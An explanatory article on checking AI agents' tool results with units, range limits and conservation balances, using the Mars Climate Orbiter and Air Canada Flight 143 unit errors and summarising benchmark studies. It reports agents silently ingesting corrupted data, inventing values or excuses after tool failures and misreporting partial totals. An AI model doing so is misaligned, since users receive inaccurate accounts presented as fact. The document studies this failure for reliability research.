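# Catching physically impossible tool outputs in AI agents with units and invariant checks

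## What makes a tool result impossible, and which checks can show it

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools such as programs, web services, sensors and simulators, which do what the model can't do by writing text. The agent might ask for a tank level, a price or the output of a flow simulation, and it acts on the data the tool sends back (the tool result). Sometimes that result can't be true, as when a tank holds more than its capacity or a simulated reservoir gains mass that nobody pumped in. Scientists and engineers built checks for this problem long before language models existed. They attach units to numbers so that a program can't add metres to seconds, set upper and lower limits on sensor readings, and compare what went into a system with what came out and what stayed. Such checks can prove some tool results wrong without anyone knowing the right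 answer, but other wrong results pass all of them.

### How a number reaches the agent

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting language models to outside programs, describes how a model calls a tool. The software around the model (the client) requests a list of tools from a server. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema (a formal template for its inputs). The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, the client sends the call, and the server returns a result, often as JSON (a text format made of named fields). The client then adds the result to the text the model reads. The model can copy a number from that result into a calculation, the arguments of the next call, or its final answer.

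A tool can also publish an output schema. Servers must then return data that fits it, and clients should verify that they do. This check establishes little, as the specification's own weather example shows. The schema requires a number called temperature, a string called conditions and a number called humidity. The sample result gives the temperature as 22.5 with no unit, and "celsius" appears only in the field's description.

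Another sample tool on the same page returns New York's temperature as text, 72°F. The number 72 would also pass validation in the first tool's temperature field, where it would mean 72°C, hotter than any air temperature on record. So would −400, which is below absolute zero. JSON Schema, the notation these templates use, has keywords for a minimum and a maximum, so a tool author could rule out −400. The weather example doesn't use them, and JSON Schema has no standard keyword for a unit.

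A valid format shows only that a field exists and holds a number. The protocol also has an error flag, but a tool that doesn't detect its own mistake leaves the flag off. The result is a silent fault, which is a wrong value in a valid format with no error message. Models miss silent faults more often than explicit errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents treated a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8% of trials, compared with 91.3% when the tool returned an explicit error.

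*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses the term "silent ingestion" for when an agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it. In one of the paper's runs, a truncated read returned only half the rows of a table. The agent summed those rows correctly but reported the result, 32,000, as total revenue "across all rows", when the correct figure was 48,750.

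### Quantities, dimensions and units

The bare 22.5 lacks a reference. ISO's *Quantities and units*, a chapter of the international vocabulary of measurement, defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference together. The reference is usually a unit, an agreed amount of the same kind of quantity. The same rod can be 5.34 m or 534 cm long, so the number alone isn't enough to determine its length.

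A quantity's dimension describes how it depends on base quantities such as length (L), mass (M) and time (T), ignoring numerical factors. Volume has the dimension L³, and force has the dimension L M T⁻². Litres and cubic metres are different units with the same dimension, related by a conversion factor of 1,000. No conversion factor links kilograms to cubic metres, because mass and volume have different dimensions, so converting between them requires the substance's density.

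A dimension check compares the dimension of a returned value with the dimension the agent asked for. A mismatch is conclusive because quantities of different dimensions are always of different kinds, according to JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of metrology. A match is much weaker evidence, because different kinds of quantity can share a dimension, as torque and energy do. The check is even less useful for ratios, which all have dimension one. It can't distinguish a humidity of 65 (percent) from a humidity of 0.65 (a fraction), or an angle in degrees from an angle in radians.

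### Impossible, implausible, and wrong but possible

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how people catch a broken calculator. Asked for 120 times 131, most of us expect something around 10,000 that ends in zero. Every whole-number multiple of 120 ends in zero, so we can tell that 15,727 is impossible without working out the product. "Around 10,000" is only a rough estimate, so an answer far from it is worth checking but not necessarily impossible. An answer of 15,790 meets both expectations and is still wrong, because the product is 15,720.

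"It ends in zero" is an invariant, a statement that every correct result must satisfy. The same paper treats a tool error as worth fixing when d(o, o*) > ε, where o is the tool's output, o* is the correct output, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest deviation that does the task no harm. An agent at work doesn't have o*, so it can't calculate this distance, but it can check whether o satisfies an invariant. A violation proves that something is wrong, but a pass proves very little because an incorrect output can also satisfy the invariant.

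A result is *impossible* if it contradicts a law, a definition or inputs the agent already has. It is *implausible* if it is unusual but contradicts none of these. A result can also be *wrong but possible*, such as a reading of 22.5°C when the air is actually at 12°C.

Official statisticians have for years used nearly the same division for their validation rules, which they call "edits". A hard edit must hold for logical or mathematical reasons. The European Commission's *Data validation in business statistics* gives the example that children can't be older than their parents. A value that fails a hard edit is "erroneous", and one that fails only a soft edit is "suspicious". The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's standard *Data editing and validation of input data* (2019) warns that an outlier may be a correct extreme value. It also lists unit mistakes as systematic errors, which tend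 to push data in one direction, and says they need their own treatment.

*BSRN Global Network recommended QC tests, V2.0*, by Long and Dutton, gives atmospheric radiation stations one set of limits headed "physically possible" and a narrower set headed "extremely rare". For infrared radiation coming down from the sky, the possible range is 40 to 700 watts per square metre, and the narrower range is 60 to 500. The network would therefore treat a reading of 550 as implausible and a reading of 750 as impossible.

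Every verdict of "impossible" rests on premises. Long and Dutton set the lowest "physically possible" value for incoming sunlight at −4. Sunlight can't be negative, but working instruments can read slightly below zero at night, so the limit has to allow for those readings. Rejecting a temperature of −400°C relies on thermodynamics, which is a safe premise. Rejecting an overfull tank relies on a capacity figure that somebody typed into a file. If that figure is out of date, the check will reject a true reading.

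### One tank, five returned values

A tank with a capacity of 2.0 m³ holds 0.5 m³ of water. A pump adds 0.1 m³ a minute for 10 minutes, and nothing flows out. The tank should now hold 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 m³. The agent calls a level tool to read the actual volume and can run three checks on the result.

The dimension check asks whether the returned unit has the dimension L³. The range check tests whether the value lies between a lower and an upper bound, here 0 and 2.0 m³. The conservation check tests whether the water balances, by way of a residual, the amount by which the balance fails to close:

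residual = reported volume − (starting volume + inflow − outflow)

Instruments have measurement error, so the check accepts any residual up to a tolerance. Suppose the two level readings are each accurate to within 0.01 m³ and the flow meter is accurate to within 2%, which is 0.02 m³ on the 1.0 m³ pumped. The errors can total at most 0.04 m³, so that is the tolerance.

| Returned value | What went wrong | Dimension check | Range check | Conservation check |
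|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kg | The tool returned a mass | Fails | Can't run | Can't run |
| 1,500, no unit | The tool meant litres; the agent assumes m³ | Can't run | Fails | Fails (residual 1,498.5 m³) |
| 2.6 m³ | More water than the tank can hold | Passes | Fails | Fails (residual 1.1 m³) |
| 1.8 m³ | 0.3 m³ of water from nowhere | Passes | Passes | Fails (residual 0.3 m³) |
| 1.5 m³ | The reading comes from a different tank | Passes | Passes | Passes (residual 0) |

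The 1.5 kg result contains the number the agent expects. Without its unit label, it passes the range check and the balance check with a residual of zero, even though 1.5 kg of water is about 1.5 litres, a thousandth of what should be in the tank. The label is the only evidence of the fault. A dimension check needs only that label and the dimension the agent wants, not any facts about the tank, so it takes little work to apply. Some programming languages run it automatically through unit types.

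The dimension check can't test the bare 1,500 because it has no unit. The tool measured correctly, and if it had returned "1,500 L", a program could have converted the value to 1.5 m³. The conversion is necessary because litres and cubic metres share a dimension, so code that compares dimensions and then stores the raw number would keep the mistake. The range check catches the bare 1,500 only because the conversion factor is so large. If the tool worked in cubic yards, it would return about 1.96, which is just under the tank's capacity of 2.0 m³. The range check would pass that value, and only the balance check would catch the error, with a residual of 0.46 m³.

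A size comparison has the same weakness. *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a program that checks the quantities in summaries against the source text. It first compares dimensions and returns a unit error if they differ. A separate magnitude check then looks for quantities that differ by at least a factor of ten, or |log₁₀(q_s/q_e)| ≥ 1, where q_s is the quantity in the summary and q_e is the one in the evidence. If the expected value is 1.5, the litre mistake scores 3 and the cubic-yard mistake scores about 0.12, so the magnitude check would catch only the litre mistake.

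To tell whether 2.6 m³ is impossible, the agent needs a bound. The lower bound is zero for any volume, but the upper bound depends on the tank. Bounds can also vary with conditions. Long and Dutton calculate their upper limit for sunlight from the sun's height and its distance from the Earth, and the limit falls to 100 watts per square metre when the sun is below the horizon. A reading of 550 can therefore pass at noon and fail at midnight, whereas a fixed limit high enough for noon would accept it at both times.

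According to FAO's standard, some data providers write 0 when a value is missing, and a range check can miss this. A tank can be empty, so a level tool that returns 0 whenever it loses its sensor will still pass the range check. The balance in this example would expose the false 0 with a residual of −1.5 m³.

The 1.8 m³ result shows why a conservation check is worth the extra work. The result has the right unit and fits in the tank, so to reject it the agent needs the starting volume, the inflow, the outflow and the governing law, which is conservation of mass. Volume is conserved only while the density stays constant, which is a fair assumption for water over ten minutes and a poorer one for fuel that warms up in the sun.

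The failed balance proves that the reported volume, the starting volume, the flows and the assumptions can't all be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong. The level tool may be wrong, or the pump may have run at 0.13 m³ a minute, in which case 1.8 m³ is the true volume and the flow figure is wrong. An agent that discards the level reading and keeps the pump figure at this point is guessing.

A check's tolerance determines how small a discrepancy it can find. The US fuel tank rules in eCFR's *Methods of release detection for tanks* contain a real version of the tank balance. Operators who use inventory control record the fuel added, withdrawn and remaining each operating day. The monthly check has to detect a release of 1.0% of the flow-through plus 130 gallons. For a site that moves 10,000 gallons a month, that comes to 230 gallons, and the rule doesn't require the check to find smaller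 leaks. A tighter tolerance would catch smaller leaks but cause more false alarms from ordinary measurement error.

Long and Dutton vary their tolerance with the conditions. Total sunlight should equal the sum of its direct and scattered parts, and they allow a mismatch of 8% when the sun is high and 15% when it is low. When the sum falls below 50 watts per square metre, they record "test not possible" instead of a pass or a failure. An agent's checks need this third result too, because a forced yes or no would mislead in three cells of the table above.

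The tolerance can be tiny when no sensors are involved. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) applies invariants to ordinary software tools. In a retail database, for example, an item's price must be positive, and the net payment on an order must equal the item total unless the customer cancelled. The paper's checker uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ for linear relations between fields.

The 1.5 m³ reading from the wrong tank passes every check. If the pump data are right, the agent's own tank also holds 1.5 m³, so the agent has the correct number by accident and no harm follows yet. But if the agent's tank had a leak and really held 1.2 m³, its own reading would fail the balance by 0.3 m³ and expose the leak, while the other tank's reading would hide it. The agent could catch a mixed-up query by comparing a tank identifier in the result with the one in its call, but this would miss two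 sensors that an installer had wired to each other's names. The checks also miss the revenue total of 32,000, because no law of physics fixes a company's revenue. To catch that error, the agent would have needed to know from another source how many rows to expect.

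## Two unit errors in flight: Mars Climate Orbiter and Air Canada Flight 143

A number in the wrong unit can still pass a dimension check. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, to such a mistake in 1999. Another caused an Air Canada Boeing 767 to run out of fuel in mid-flight in 1983. Both faults were silent, though neither involved an AI agent. Official investigators published the figures, so each check can be tried on real numbers.

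### The thruster file

Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning flywheels to keep itself pointed the right way. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar array tended to turn the spacecraft, and the wheels built up momentum as they resisted. From time to time, the spacecraft fired small thrusters so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory needed to know the size of every push to work out where it was.

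NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the error to a mismatch of units between two programs. After a thruster firing, a ground program called SM_FORCES (for "small forces") used data from the spacecraft to calculate the impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts, and wrote it to a file for the navigation software. The project's interface specification required newton-seconds (N·s), but SM_FORCES wrote pound-force seconds (lbf·s), and the navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the software underestimated the effect of every thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. NASA's training case study *Lost In Translation* (2009) wrongly describes the figures as 4.45 times too large.

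Even one small thruster firing could cause a large position error. Suppose a firing delivers 4.45 N·s, which is 1.00 lbf·s, and the file records it as 1.00. At the orbiter's launch mass of 629 kg, the real change in velocity is 7.1 mm/s, but the navigation software reads the value as 1.00 N·s and calculates 1.6 mm/s. If uncorrected, the difference of 5.5 mm/s adds up to a position error of about 47 km over 100 days.

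The pushes also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day so that the sunlight's effect would cancel out. They later dropped the flip, and nobody told the navigators.

| Closest approach to Mars | Altitude |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, on 15 September 1999 | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates over the following week | 150–170 km |
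| Estimate about an hour before arrival | As low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude considered survivable | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with corrected thruster data | 57 km |

On 23 September the orbiter's signal vanished 49 seconds earlier than predicted as it passed behind Mars. NASA never picked it up again.

### Trying the checks on the impulse

Newton-seconds and pound-force seconds have the same dimension, M L T⁻¹, because both are units of force (M L T⁻²) multiplied by time. A program that compared only dimensions would therefore have accepted the file even if every number in it had been correctly labeled with its unit. It would have rejected a file that contained forces or firing times instead of impulses.

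A loose range check does no better. Thruster firings vary in length, so a range wide enough to accept them all would probably accept both 1.00 and 4.45. A test for errors of a factor of ten or more would also miss the error, since it is only a factor of 4.45.

A tight range check could in principle have caught the error, because the file's value would have been 22% of the expected impulse (the thruster's rated force multiplied by the firing time). But whoever set the range would have needed the rated force in newtons. The board traced the fault to thruster performance data in English units inside SM_FORCES, and a bound copied from that data without conversion would have been wrong by the same factor.

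A label reading "lbf·s" beside each number would have exposed the fault. The receiving program could have rejected the file or multiplied by 4.45, and a language with unit types can refuse to run code that mixes the two units. But the label has to come from the calculation itself. The interface specification already gave the unit as N·s, and the navigators trusted it. If a programmer had copied that unit onto every line of the file, a label check would have passed the bad numbers. A unit field in an AI tool's output schema has the same weakness.

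That leaves comparison with evidence that didn't come through SM_FORCES, which the project had in the orbiter's own calculations and the tracking data. The orbiter's computer correctly calculated the velocity changes in metric units and sent them to Earth. For any one firing, its result and the SM_FORCES result should have differed by a factor of about 4.45, and a ratio consistently near 4.45 strongly suggests that pounds of force were confused with newtons. The navigators didn't learn until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending these figures. The board thought that comparing them with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem.

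The tracking data were the other source. The spacecraft's motion towards or away from Earth shifts the frequency of its radio signal (the Doppler effect), so its speed along that line can be calculated from the shift. Subtracting the predicted speed from the measured one leaves a residual. But the thrusters pushed mostly sideways to the line between the spacecraft and Earth. If a push points 80° away from that line, Doppler tracking measures only 17% of it, and the missing 5.5 millimetres per second shrinks to about 1. There was a residual, but it was a poor guide to the fault's size.

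### What the navigators noticed

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the thruster files because of format errors and faulty data on the spacecraft's orientation. They modelled the firings themselves, using emails from the contractor to learn when each one happened. By April 1999 engineers had repaired the files so that they loaded properly, but the files contained the wrong unit. Within a week of starting to use them, the navigation team could see that the files understated the effect of the firings.

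As the orbiter neared Mars, the team calculated its path from Doppler and distance measurements together, from Doppler alone, and from distance alone. The Doppler-only calculations consistently put the orbiter closer to the planet than the others did, and nobody resolved the disagreement.

NASA's board gave several reasons for the inaction. The navigators raised the conflicts by email instead of through the formal procedure for reporting anomalies. The operations project was running three missions at once, with a single navigator assigned to this one. The team also assumed that the orbiter resembled Mars Global Surveyor, an earlier spacecraft whose symmetrical solar arrays caused much less trouble. The board also found a widespread belief that orbiting Mars was routine. In its second report, in March 2000, the board placed the lack of discipline in reporting and following up problems "at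 the heart" of the navigation failure.

*The dark side of space disaster theories*, a secondary account in The Space Review, adds that managers wouldn't respond to the navigators' concerns until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". If so, the managers asked for the wrong thing, because a persistent residual, like the failed tank balance, shows only that something is wrong, not where the spacecraft is. The navigators needed help finding that out.

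The last estimate, 110 km, was still above the survivable limit of 80 km, so it would have passed a range check. But the estimate had dropped by 116 km in eight days with no further course correction. A drop that large should also have cast doubt on the method that produced the 110 km figure. Shortly before arrival, the team discussed a fifth course correction, held in reserve, that could have raised the orbit, but they hadn't done the analysis or testing it required. It also conflicted with the arrival sequence already loaded on board, and changing the orbit might have delayed the orbiter past the date when another spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, needed it as a radio relay.

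Four days after the loss, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers to discuss the discrepancies in the velocity data. Two days later, the project had found the factor of 4.45.

### 1.77 of what, per litre?

Air Canada Flight 143 was due to fly from Montreal to Edmonton, with a stop in Ottawa, on 23 July 1983. Its fuel gauges were blank, so the crew and technicians had to work out the fuel by hand. *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (Lockwood, 1985) reconstructs what they did. Technicians pulled calibrated rods called drip sticks from under the wings and read the fuel's depth in centimetres. A table converted the depth to litres. The last step was to convert litres to kilograms, which nobody in the cockpit had been trained to do.

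Air Canada's 767s measured fuel in kilograms, while the rest of its fleet used pounds. When First Officer Quintal asked the fueller for the fuel's "specific gravity", the fueller gave him the usual figure, 1.77, without its unit, pounds per litre. The flight plan called for at least 22,300 kg of fuel.

| Step | As probably calculated in Montreal | Correct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel in the two tanks | 3,758 + 3,924 = 7,682 litres | The same |
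| Its mass | 7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597 "kg" (really pounds) | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Mass still to load | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 "kg" | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Litres to load | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 | 16,120 ÷ 1.77 × 2.2 = 20,036 |

The fueller suggested rounding up to 5,000 litres, a quarter of what the flight still needed. The aircraft then had about 12,700 litres, or roughly 10,200 kg, less than half the required minimum. Both engines stopped on the way to Edmonton. Captain Pearson, who flew gliders, landed at a disused military airfield in Gimli, Manitoba. Everyone got out safely, and investigators found both tanks dry.

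Jet fuel cannot weigh 1.77 kg per litre, because it is a kerosene, which is lighter than water, and a litre of water weighs about 1 kg. Air Canada's manual gave the fuel's specific gravity (its density divided by that of water) as 0.80. A rule that rejected any fuel density above 1 kg per litre would have stopped the calculation at its second step, without anyone needing to know the exact density that day or suspect that pounds had got in. The size of the error also pointed to its cause, because 1.77 divided by 0.80 is about 2.2, the number of pounds in a kilogram.

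The bound has to apply to the conversion factor because the totals looked plausible. An aircraft that needs 22,300 kg of fuel could well have 13,597 kg on board. A tool that returned only the total would hide the impossible factor, although an agent that also knew the fuel's volume could recover the factor by dividing the total by that volume.

Pounds per litre and kilograms per litre are both mass divided by volume, so a dimension check would miss the mix-up if the figures were labelled with their actual units, as with the thruster file. But the figure was called specific gravity, which is a ratio and has dimension one. Litres multiplied by a pure number are still litres, so a strict check would have rejected an answer in kilograms. It would also have rejected the answer from the correct figure, 0.80, so the crew couldn't have used it to tell which figure was right. Specific gravity has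 to be multiplied by the density of water to give the density of the fuel, but people who work in kilograms and litres skip that step because the density of water is 1 kilogram per litre.

### Rechecking with the same number

Captain Pearson checked the fuel figures for Flight 143 on his flight computer, a circular slide rule, and found them mathematically correct, which they were if the factor of 1.77 was right. In Ottawa the crew asked for a new measurement. The technicians found 11,430 litres, the fueller there supplied a factor of 1.78, and Pearson calculated a little over 20,000. One technician remembered that Pearson gave this number without a unit.

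That result agreed with the Montreal figure once the crew allowed for the fuel burned on the way, so they accepted it. The agreement was weak evidence, because a residual of zero stays at zero when every term in a balance is too large by the same factor. A balance can expose a scale error only if at least one term comes from a source that doesn't share the error.

The fuel burn could have been that term, but only barely. By Lockwood's figures, the crew's fuel figure fell by about 2,100 between the two airports, while the tanks lost roughly 1,250 litres, or 1,000 kg. A balance that used the burn in true kilograms would have been off by about 1,100, or 5% of the supposed load, which is too small for a rough comparison to catch.

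One technician in Montreal, Ouellet, thought he had to cut the result by about half to get kilograms, but he didn't know the exact figure. He ran out of room on his paper and left the sum to the others. That same morning in Edmonton, a fueller and another captain had done the conversion correctly for the same aircraft. The captain knew from experience that the factor should be around 0.8, and the fueller did such conversions regularly to keep track of what was left in his truck, so both had a rough sense of the plausible range for the density.

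The blank fuel gauges were also a warning. They had worked all the way to Montreal, where Ouellet blanked them by resetting a circuit breaker during a test. But the captain who brought the plane in had told Pearson about a problem with the fuel system, and Pearson concluded that the aircraft had been flying without working gauges for at least a day. An ambiguous log entry and the blank gauges were consistent with this. Air Canada's rules required at least two of the three gauges to work. Pearson read the rule and saw that it forbade the flight, but he believed that the maintenance department had the authority to override it and had done so.

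For reasons like these, Lockwood called the "metric mix-up" explanation "simplistic and inaccurate". He also blamed the airline, because it had removed the third crew member who had handled fuel calculations and never clearly gave the job to anyone else. That criticism is fair, but the aircraft would still have had enough fuel if someone had divided by 2.2 to convert pounds to kilograms.

NASA's navigators had independent evidence for five months that the thruster file was wrong, but they didn't press the issue. The crew of Flight 143, by contrast, rechecked their fuel calculations repeatedly, but used a factor in pounds per litre every time, so more checking only made them more confident. Air Canada later removed the words "specific gravity" from its fuel form.

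## Whether language models notice wrong tool results unaided

One captain caught the unit problem on Flight 143's aircraft that morning because he knew roughly what a litre of jet fuel weighs. The text used to train language models also covers jet fuel, tank sizes and the weather in Beijing. If models checked each tool result against what they learned from that text, developers might not need to build separate checks. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by secretly altering tool results and recording how the models respond.

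### A broken calculator and a household robot

In the calculator experiment by Sun and colleagues, five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5) were given a calculator's result for each of 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The faulty calculator changed a digit (25 became 21), added or removed digits (205) or flipped the sign (−25). Models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47% lower than without a calculator.

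A short disclaimer warned the model that "the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked it to verify the output. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 had less room to improve, rising from 86% to 89% and from 93% to 95%. But the models could solve many of these problems without the tool, so a warned model could do the arithmetic itself, while an agent that reads a tank level usually has no way to work out the level on its own.

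The team also asked the models to accept or reject each result in an even mix of right and wrong ones. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 judged correctly 92% of the time without a warning. The larger models rejected most wrong answers to equations they couldn't solve, so a model can sometimes detect an error without knowing the correct answer. When warned, the smaller models, GPT-3.5 and Command-R, also rejected many correct results.

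The models rejected results more often when the fault had changed more characters, but not when the numerical error was larger. A range check, by contrast, responds only to the value.

The same researchers ran a more natural test with ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated robot follows household instructions. One tool named the objects in the robot's camera image, and another planned its next action. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to reject wrong outputs, for example a step forward into an obstacle, or a tomato labelled as an apple when the task needed the tomato. The disclaimer made little difference here. On the F1 scale, which combines missed errors and false alarms into a score out of 100, GPT-4o went from 43 to 42 on planned actions and stayed at 68 on object labels. A checklist of specific possible errors helped more in some cases, raising Gemini's score on planned actions from 49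 to 63.

### Noticing a fault in the middle of a task

The models in those tests judged one result at a time. An agent carrying out a task has a plan to follow and several more tool calls to make, and nobody asks it to judge each result. Kraishan tested agents under these conditions on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and vehicles.

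Each trial had at most one planted fault:

- a timeout
- a tool that had disappeared
- a parameter that had changed its name
- a silently altered result

The first three produced an error message. The fourth was a silent fault that changed a number by 20 to 60%, removed an item from a list, or replaced a field. After the fault, the tools worked normally again.

The six models formed three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. The first model in each pair is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it acts. The total of 1,920 trials included a fault-free condition, two runs of everything and an extra set of trials for one pair. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

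| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A silently altered result | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

Scores for the three kinds of explicit error were within a point of one another, although the errors call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and much less to the data.

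These percentages depend on how Kraishan coded detection. Another language model judged each trial from one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without being told whether the trial contained a fault. To test the judge, Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand, and the two agreed on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded. An agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it was counted as having missed it.

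Agents complained about 58.8% of altered results but also about 26.8% of correct ones, so some of their complaints about altered results were probably luck. If they would have complained in 26.8% of the altered trials anyway, the alteration prompted a complaint in only about 44% of the remaining trials.

Many of the altered values, however, would have been hard for an agent to notice. The tank from earlier can hold 2.0 m³ and actually contains 1.5 m³. Raising the reading by more than a third would put it above the tank's capacity, but a smaller increase, or any cut of 20 to 60%, gives a volume that the tank could hold. The balance check would catch all of these errors, because the smallest is 0.3 m³ and the tolerance is 0.04 m³, but the agent would need the starting volume and the flows to run it. Kraishan doesn't report detection separately for impossible and merely wrong values, so the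 58.8% is weak evidence of how often agents catch a reading above the tank's capacity.

Reasoning models were no safer than their non-reasoning counterparts on the same tasks and faults. They treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, which left recovery about the same. The gap in noticing was widest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. Three pairs of models are too few to show that reasoning models in general behave this way.

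Silent faults also did little damage to the final state of the simulated environment. The final state matched that of a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials with altered data, compared with 63.3% when both runs were fault-free. But the final state doesn't reflect every harm to the user. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it misinforms the user without changing the account.

Kraishan then added a line to the prompt for the Claude pair, telling the agent to "briefly check whether the result is what you expected" after every tool call. Detection of silent faults barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

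### Faults built to be noticeable

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark that includes silent faults an attentive agent ought to catch. It has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, and each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. Each kind is either explicit or silent, and either affects only the first call or persists however often the agent tries.

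If the fault affects only the first call, the correct recovery is to call the tool again. If it persists, the agent should get the same information or perform the same action another way. If the task offers no other way, the agent should stop and report the failure. The recovery rate counts only runs in which the agent met the fault.

A language model wrote the corrupted data and was told to make each fault detectable by common sense or basic logic, without looking anything up. One of the nine categories is "physics violation", with examples such as −5 items in stock, a price of −$50 and a city at −50°C. Stock can't be negative, but Yakutsk does reach −50°C in winter. Other categories include totals that don't match the listed items and records updated before their creation.

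The table gives task success for six of the nine models tested, omitting GPT-5.5 and two smaller Qwen models. The "warned" columns show results when the prompt mentioned possible tool failures.

| Model | No fault | Silent fault, first call only | Same, warned | Silent fault, every call | Same, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71% | 7% | 43% | 9% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 6% | 28% | 6% | 25% |
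| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 12% | 26% | 10% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 8% | 15% | 9% | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 10% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42% | 3% | 10% | 2% | 6% |

Without the warning, a single corrupted result ruined most runs, even though calling the same tool again would have returned good data. These figures are more worrying than Kraishan's, because here the evidence of the fault was plainly visible. But Zhu and colleagues don't break the results down by category, so the benchmark doesn't show how agents did on physics violations alone.

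Warned agents also recovered less often from silent faults than from explicit errors. Averaged over all nine models, they recovered from 81% of explicit errors that affected only the first call, but from only about 28% of the matching silent faults. For persistent faults, the figures were 38% for explicit errors and about 18% for silent faults. The two gaps average 37 points. The gap for persistent faults is smaller mainly because agents often failed to recover even from the explicit ones.

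Larger models were better at recovery, but only slightly. Among the six models with published weights, each tenfold increase in parameters (the values a model learns in training) raised success on fault-free tasks by 17.9 points. It raised the recovery rate, over explicit and silent faults together, by only 4.9 points, so success on fault-free tasks improved 3.66 times as fast. These trends are rough, though, because the six models come from different developers and differ in much more than size.

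*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also found that altered results caused the most trouble, compared with confusing tool descriptions, unclear user requests and runtime failures. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 97.9% success on clean tasks and 45.5% when the returned data was noisy, incomplete or contradictory, and none reached 60% on the altered data. Part of that drop was unavoidable, because some of the alterations removed evidence the agent needed. In a sample of the most severe of these cases, a human could recover at least part of the answer only 35% of the time.

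### Why one warning worked and another didn't

The warning in ToolMaze raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on first-call silent faults from 7% to 43%, while Kraishan's extra line had no effect. The two prompts told the agent to look for different things. Kraishan asked the agent whether the result was what it expected, but an agent that looks up an account balance often has no expectation. ToolMaze warned the agent that tools might fail or return unexpected data, and told it to check that no fields were missing, that the values were reasonable and that their types suited the next step.

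The standard prompts also differed. Kraishan's already included an instruction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so the extra line added little new information. ToolMaze's didn't mention failure and included the rule "never substitute a tool result with internal knowledge". An agent that follows this rule literally might pass on a price of −$50.

The ToolMaze warning also included advice on handling a bad result. Another combination of tools might work, and the agent should stop and report the problem if nothing did. The sample failure message also mentioned a retry. This advice seems to have helped, because some warned agents also did much better with explicit errors, which are hard to miss. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 49% to 76% when the first call returned an error message. Advice on recovery can't fully explain Gemini 3.1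 Pro's improvement, though, because it gained only 6 points on those errors and 36 on the matching silent faults.

Separate evidence suggests that agents need to know they may report a failure. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models tool results that could not support any answer. When the tool's status field read "error", the models never gave a dishonest answer, meaning an invented value or excuse. When the status read "ok" and the value was redacted, corrupted, stale or otherwise unusable, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. The researchers compared prompts meant to prevent this and found that their effect depended on whether they named a failure state the model could report. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited told the model what to do when a tool fails.

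The two experiments also differ in that Kraishan scored what agents wrote about a result, while ToolMaze scored what they did next. In one ToolMaze run, the agent recognised that the data was corrupted but called the next tool anyway, which ToolMaze scored as a failure and Kraishan would have scored as a detection. A prompt that makes such an agent stop instead of calling the next tool improves its ToolMaze result without changing its detection rate.

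The type of fault probably explains much of the difference. Telling an agent to look harder helps when the stock count is −5, but a $1,000 balance returned as $1,300 may show no sign of error. This would also fit the calculator results, where the disclaimer helped models that could redo the sum. But neither team tried the other's prompt on its own faults, so the effects of wording, advice and fault type can't be separated. Kraishan tested the extra line on only one model family, and the ToolMaze warning didn't help MiniMax-M2.7 with silent first-call faults either.

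### Making the check compulsory

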